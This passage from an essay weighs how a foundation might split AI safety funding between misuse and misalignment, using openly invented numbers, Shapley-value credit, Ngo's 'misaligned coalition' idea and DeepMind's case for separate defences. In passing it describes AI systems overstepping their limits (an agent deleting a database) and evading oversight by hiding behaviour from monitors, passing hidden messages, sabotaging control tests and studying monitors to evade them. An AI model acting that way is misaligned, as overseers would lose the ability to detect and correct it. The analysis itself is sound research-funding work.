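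Both advisers could defend their choices. The first treats jailbreaks as Narayanan and colleagues do, and leaves out overreaching agents because better engineering, in this adviser's view, will deal with them. The second follows Marks on jailbreaks and Anthropic's system card on agents. Calling sanctioned harm misuse contradicts the DeepMind definition but can fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of malicious use. A third adviser might put jailbreaks in both categories, as the DeepMind definitions allow, and the categories would then total more than 100.

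The foundation could settle the dispute by adopting one set of definitions, but it might still allocate its budget poorly. Dividing money in proportion to harm makes sense only if all harms are equally easy to prevent. More money may achieve little if nobody knows how to reduce a large harm, while a small harm may be cheap to fix.

### Funding what each intervention prevents

The foundation could instead ask how much of each kind of harm an intervention would prevent, and at what cost. The table below uses the same forecast, and its other numbers are also invented. Each figure is the harm an intervention would prevent if the foundation funded nothing else.

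| Intervention | Clear misuse (40) | Clear misalignment (30) | Jailbreaks (15) | Agent overreach (10) | Sanctioned harm (5) | Total | Cost | Prevented per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and account checks | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 | $4 million | 4.5 |
| Training models to weigh norms and ask before acting | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 | $5 million | 3 |
| Narrow permissions and approvals for agents | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 15 | $2 million | 7.5 |
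| Legal and contractual limits on official uses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | $0.5 million | 4 |

The two advisers' disagreement about jailbreaks no longer affects the budget, because classifiers prevent 6 units of harm from jailbreaks whether those count as misuse or misalignment. The method also brings sanctioned harm back into consideration. Sanctioned harm totals only 5 units, but in this example limits on official uses prevent more harm per dollar than alignment training does.

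The ranking means nothing, because different invented numbers would reverse it. The foundation would also need twenty estimates of effectiveness and four of cost, in addition to the five estimates of harm that the first method required. Some of these estimates are feasible. For example, a company can test how many known jailbreaks a classifier blocks, although Schwinn and colleagues showed how easily such tests mislead.

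Nobody has comparable figures for alignment research. Its main benefit may come from a method that works on much more capable models several years from now, so a table covering only next year's harm would undervalue it. Open Philanthropy tried to allow for this by giving two motivations for its call, one about systems near human level and the other about systems far beyond it. A foundation could likewise make one table for present models and another for future ones, though the second would rest mostly on judgement.

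### Double counting and shared credit

In the jailbreak column, adding the units prevented by the first three interventions (6, 3 and 3, or 12 of the 15) also counts some units twice. Each figure assumes that the intervention works alone, but a better-trained model would have refused some of the attacks that a classifier blocks.

Suppose that the three interventions stop 40, 20 and 20 percent of the harm that reaches them, and that each fails independently of the others. The harm that gets through all three is

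15 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.76

Together they prevent about 9.2 units instead of 12. They prevent even less if they tend to miss the same attacks, which is likely when an attacker has found an unusual disguise.

The foundation can avoid double counting by counting only what each intervention adds to those already in place, but the result then depends on the order. Suppose the classifiers and the training are the only interventions. If the classifiers come first, they prevent 6 units, and the training prevents 20 percent of the remaining 9, which is 1.8. If the training comes first, it prevents 3 units and the classifiers prevent 4.8. The total is 7.8 either way, but each team is credited with 1.2 more units when its intervention comes first.

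One fair way to divide the credit is to average each defence's contribution over the possible orders in which the defences could be added. This rule, called the Shapley value, gives the classifiers 5.4 units and the training 2.4. It is useful for judging past work, but for the next grant the foundation should still ask what the money would add to the existing defences, since they will stay in place whoever gets the credit.

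Some harms require both misuse and misalignment. In *Misalignment and misuse*, an essay on the site AI Impacts, Grace (2020) argued that these categories become less helpful when one thinks through particular scenarios. In her example, a man called Bob gets a great business from an AI system while the system's own values determine the future, at everyone else's expense. This outcome required Bob to misuse the system and the system to be misaligned. She thought this would be a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

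If such an outcome would cause 10 units of harm, a programme that stopped Bob could truthfully report preventing 10, and so could a programme that aligned the system. Together they would still prevent only 10. The Shapley value would credit each with 5, but a foundation that could afford only one should choose the cheaper one.

Other interventions are useless alone. A system that detects suicidal users does nothing unless somebody responds, and a response team can't act unless it knows who is at risk. The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI had the detection system. A foundation that assessed detection and response separately might reject both, although together they could save lives.

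Research funded for one field can also help another. Wang and colleagues found the persona feature while studying misalignment, but developers could use it to detect a hostile customer's training data. In a budget divided by label, the cost of that discovery would appear under alignment and the benefit under misuse. Funders could reduce the problem by treating such tools as shared work and listing every use they expect, though they should count the cost only once.

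A foundation can compare only the cases it has thought to include. The table has no column for operators who give an agent too much access, or for suppliers whose software deletes backups without a delay. Sanctioned harm has a column, but many technical programmes could not pay for the remedy. Schmidt Sciences excludes policy and governance from its call, and Open Philanthropy directed such proposals to a different call. Few people have studied the neglected harms, so estimates of them are also likely to be the least reliable. It would make sense to spend a little on measuring those harms before deciding they are small.

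### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Some researchers would go further and stop dividing risks into misuse and misalignment. Ngo (2024) proposed this as a deliberate provocation in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI. He had noticed that speakers at the event disagreed about how many kinds of AI risk there are, but all included those two.

Ngo's argument starts from the change from tools to agents. A person misuses a tool by guiding it through each step, but misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful on its own. From then on, the agent may behave just like a misaligned agent that chose the same goal itself. The two cases differ only in who chose the goal, and Ngo doubts that this is the most useful way to divide them. The MJ Rathbun case gives this some support, because the agent acted in public before anyone knew whether a person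 had ordered the attack.

He then pairs technical problems from each side:

| Problem in misalignment | Counterpart in misuse | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Watching what an AI system does | Watching what users do with it | Much of the same monitoring infrastructure |
| Finding a model that only pretends to be aligned | Finding a backdoor that someone planted | Certain inputs make the model change its behaviour radically |
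| AI systems passing each other hidden messages | Jailbreaks | An input from outside leads a system to do something bad |

The first two pairs are convincing. The DeepMind plan uses monitoring and access restrictions against both misuse and misalignment, and Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to plant backdoors in models to test methods that might catch natural misalignment. The third pair fits less well. A jailbreak can be written in plain English for anyone to read, whereas a hidden message is difficult to deal with mainly because overseers don't notice it. Stopping one system from corrupting another would help with both problems, but detecting a secret code would do little against an open jailbreak.

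Ngo also thinks the distinction misleads governments, because what they should do depends more on who is involved. Misusing AI to build biological weapons, for example, could call for opposite policies depending on whether terrorists or states do it. People often discuss the danger from terrorists, who might use freely available models, which is a reason to restrict them. But Ngo says states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state will have powerful AI whether or not developers release their models, so open models might do more to help its potential victims defend themselves.

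The danger from misalignment varies in the same way. A misaligned system on a single server poses a different danger from one that serves a million customers or one that runs throughout a major army.

Ngo proposes replacing the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to seize power by illegitimate means. It could be a terrorist group or a corporation that breaks the law. Outsiders may not know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, and Ngo argues that most of the time they don't need to. He would sort coalitions by size instead. Some people fear small coalitions and worry that AI will spread too widely, while those who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. He wants a framework that addresses both fears, partly to keep AI safety from splitting into two political camps.

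The idea of a misaligned coalition covers some harm that DeepMind's areas leave out. If a developer willingly helped a government seize power illegitimately, the two would form a misaligned coalition, although neither would be misusing the model in DeepMind's sense. But someone would have to decide what is illegitimate, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree even on which lawful uses were acceptable.

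The idea also covers few of the boundary cases that have occurred. The PocketOS agent was not trying to gain power when it deleted a database, and neither was ChatGPT when it allegedly validated a teenager's despair. Ngo was talking about threats from very advanced AI, so these cases show the limited scope of his proposal but don't refute it. The foundation with $10 million would no longer face the dispute between 35 and 55 percent, but it would still have to choose between a classifier and better training.

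### Why DeepMind keeps the two apart

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because developers need different defences against bad humans than against bad AI systems. Vetting customers doesn't correct a model with bad aims of its own, since the model is already inside the company and needs some access to do its work.

Work on misuse and work on misalignment both need monitoring, but the pitfalls differ. If a monitor catches a user's jailbreak, the developer can train the model to refuse similar requests. Shah and colleagues warn that if the monitor catches the model itself misbehaving during training, penalizing the model for each alarm could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The AI Security Institute also points out that misuse safeguards are not designed to withstand a misaligned model that deliberately undermines them.

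A misaligned model also usually gets fewer chances than a person misusing one. In the tests of AI control that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, a model usually has to commit its sabotage before anyone catches it, which makes the defenders' job much easier than stopping jailbreaks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful attempts. If the developer withdraws a model after the first alarm, a model that needs only one successful attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. A criminal who opens a new account after each failure and tries up to 20 times has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰).

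The model's disadvantage disappears if nobody acts on the monitor's alarm, and a model that knows how the monitor works may evade it far more often than an opponent that doesn't. So a funder can't assume that a monitor tested against one opponent will stop the other.

Ngo's argument is strongest for work that both kinds of defence use, and DeepMind's for work where the defences differ. A funder could therefore pay once for the logs and alerts that all monitoring requires, then pay separately for tests with people who keep trying new disguises and tests with a model that has studied the monitor.
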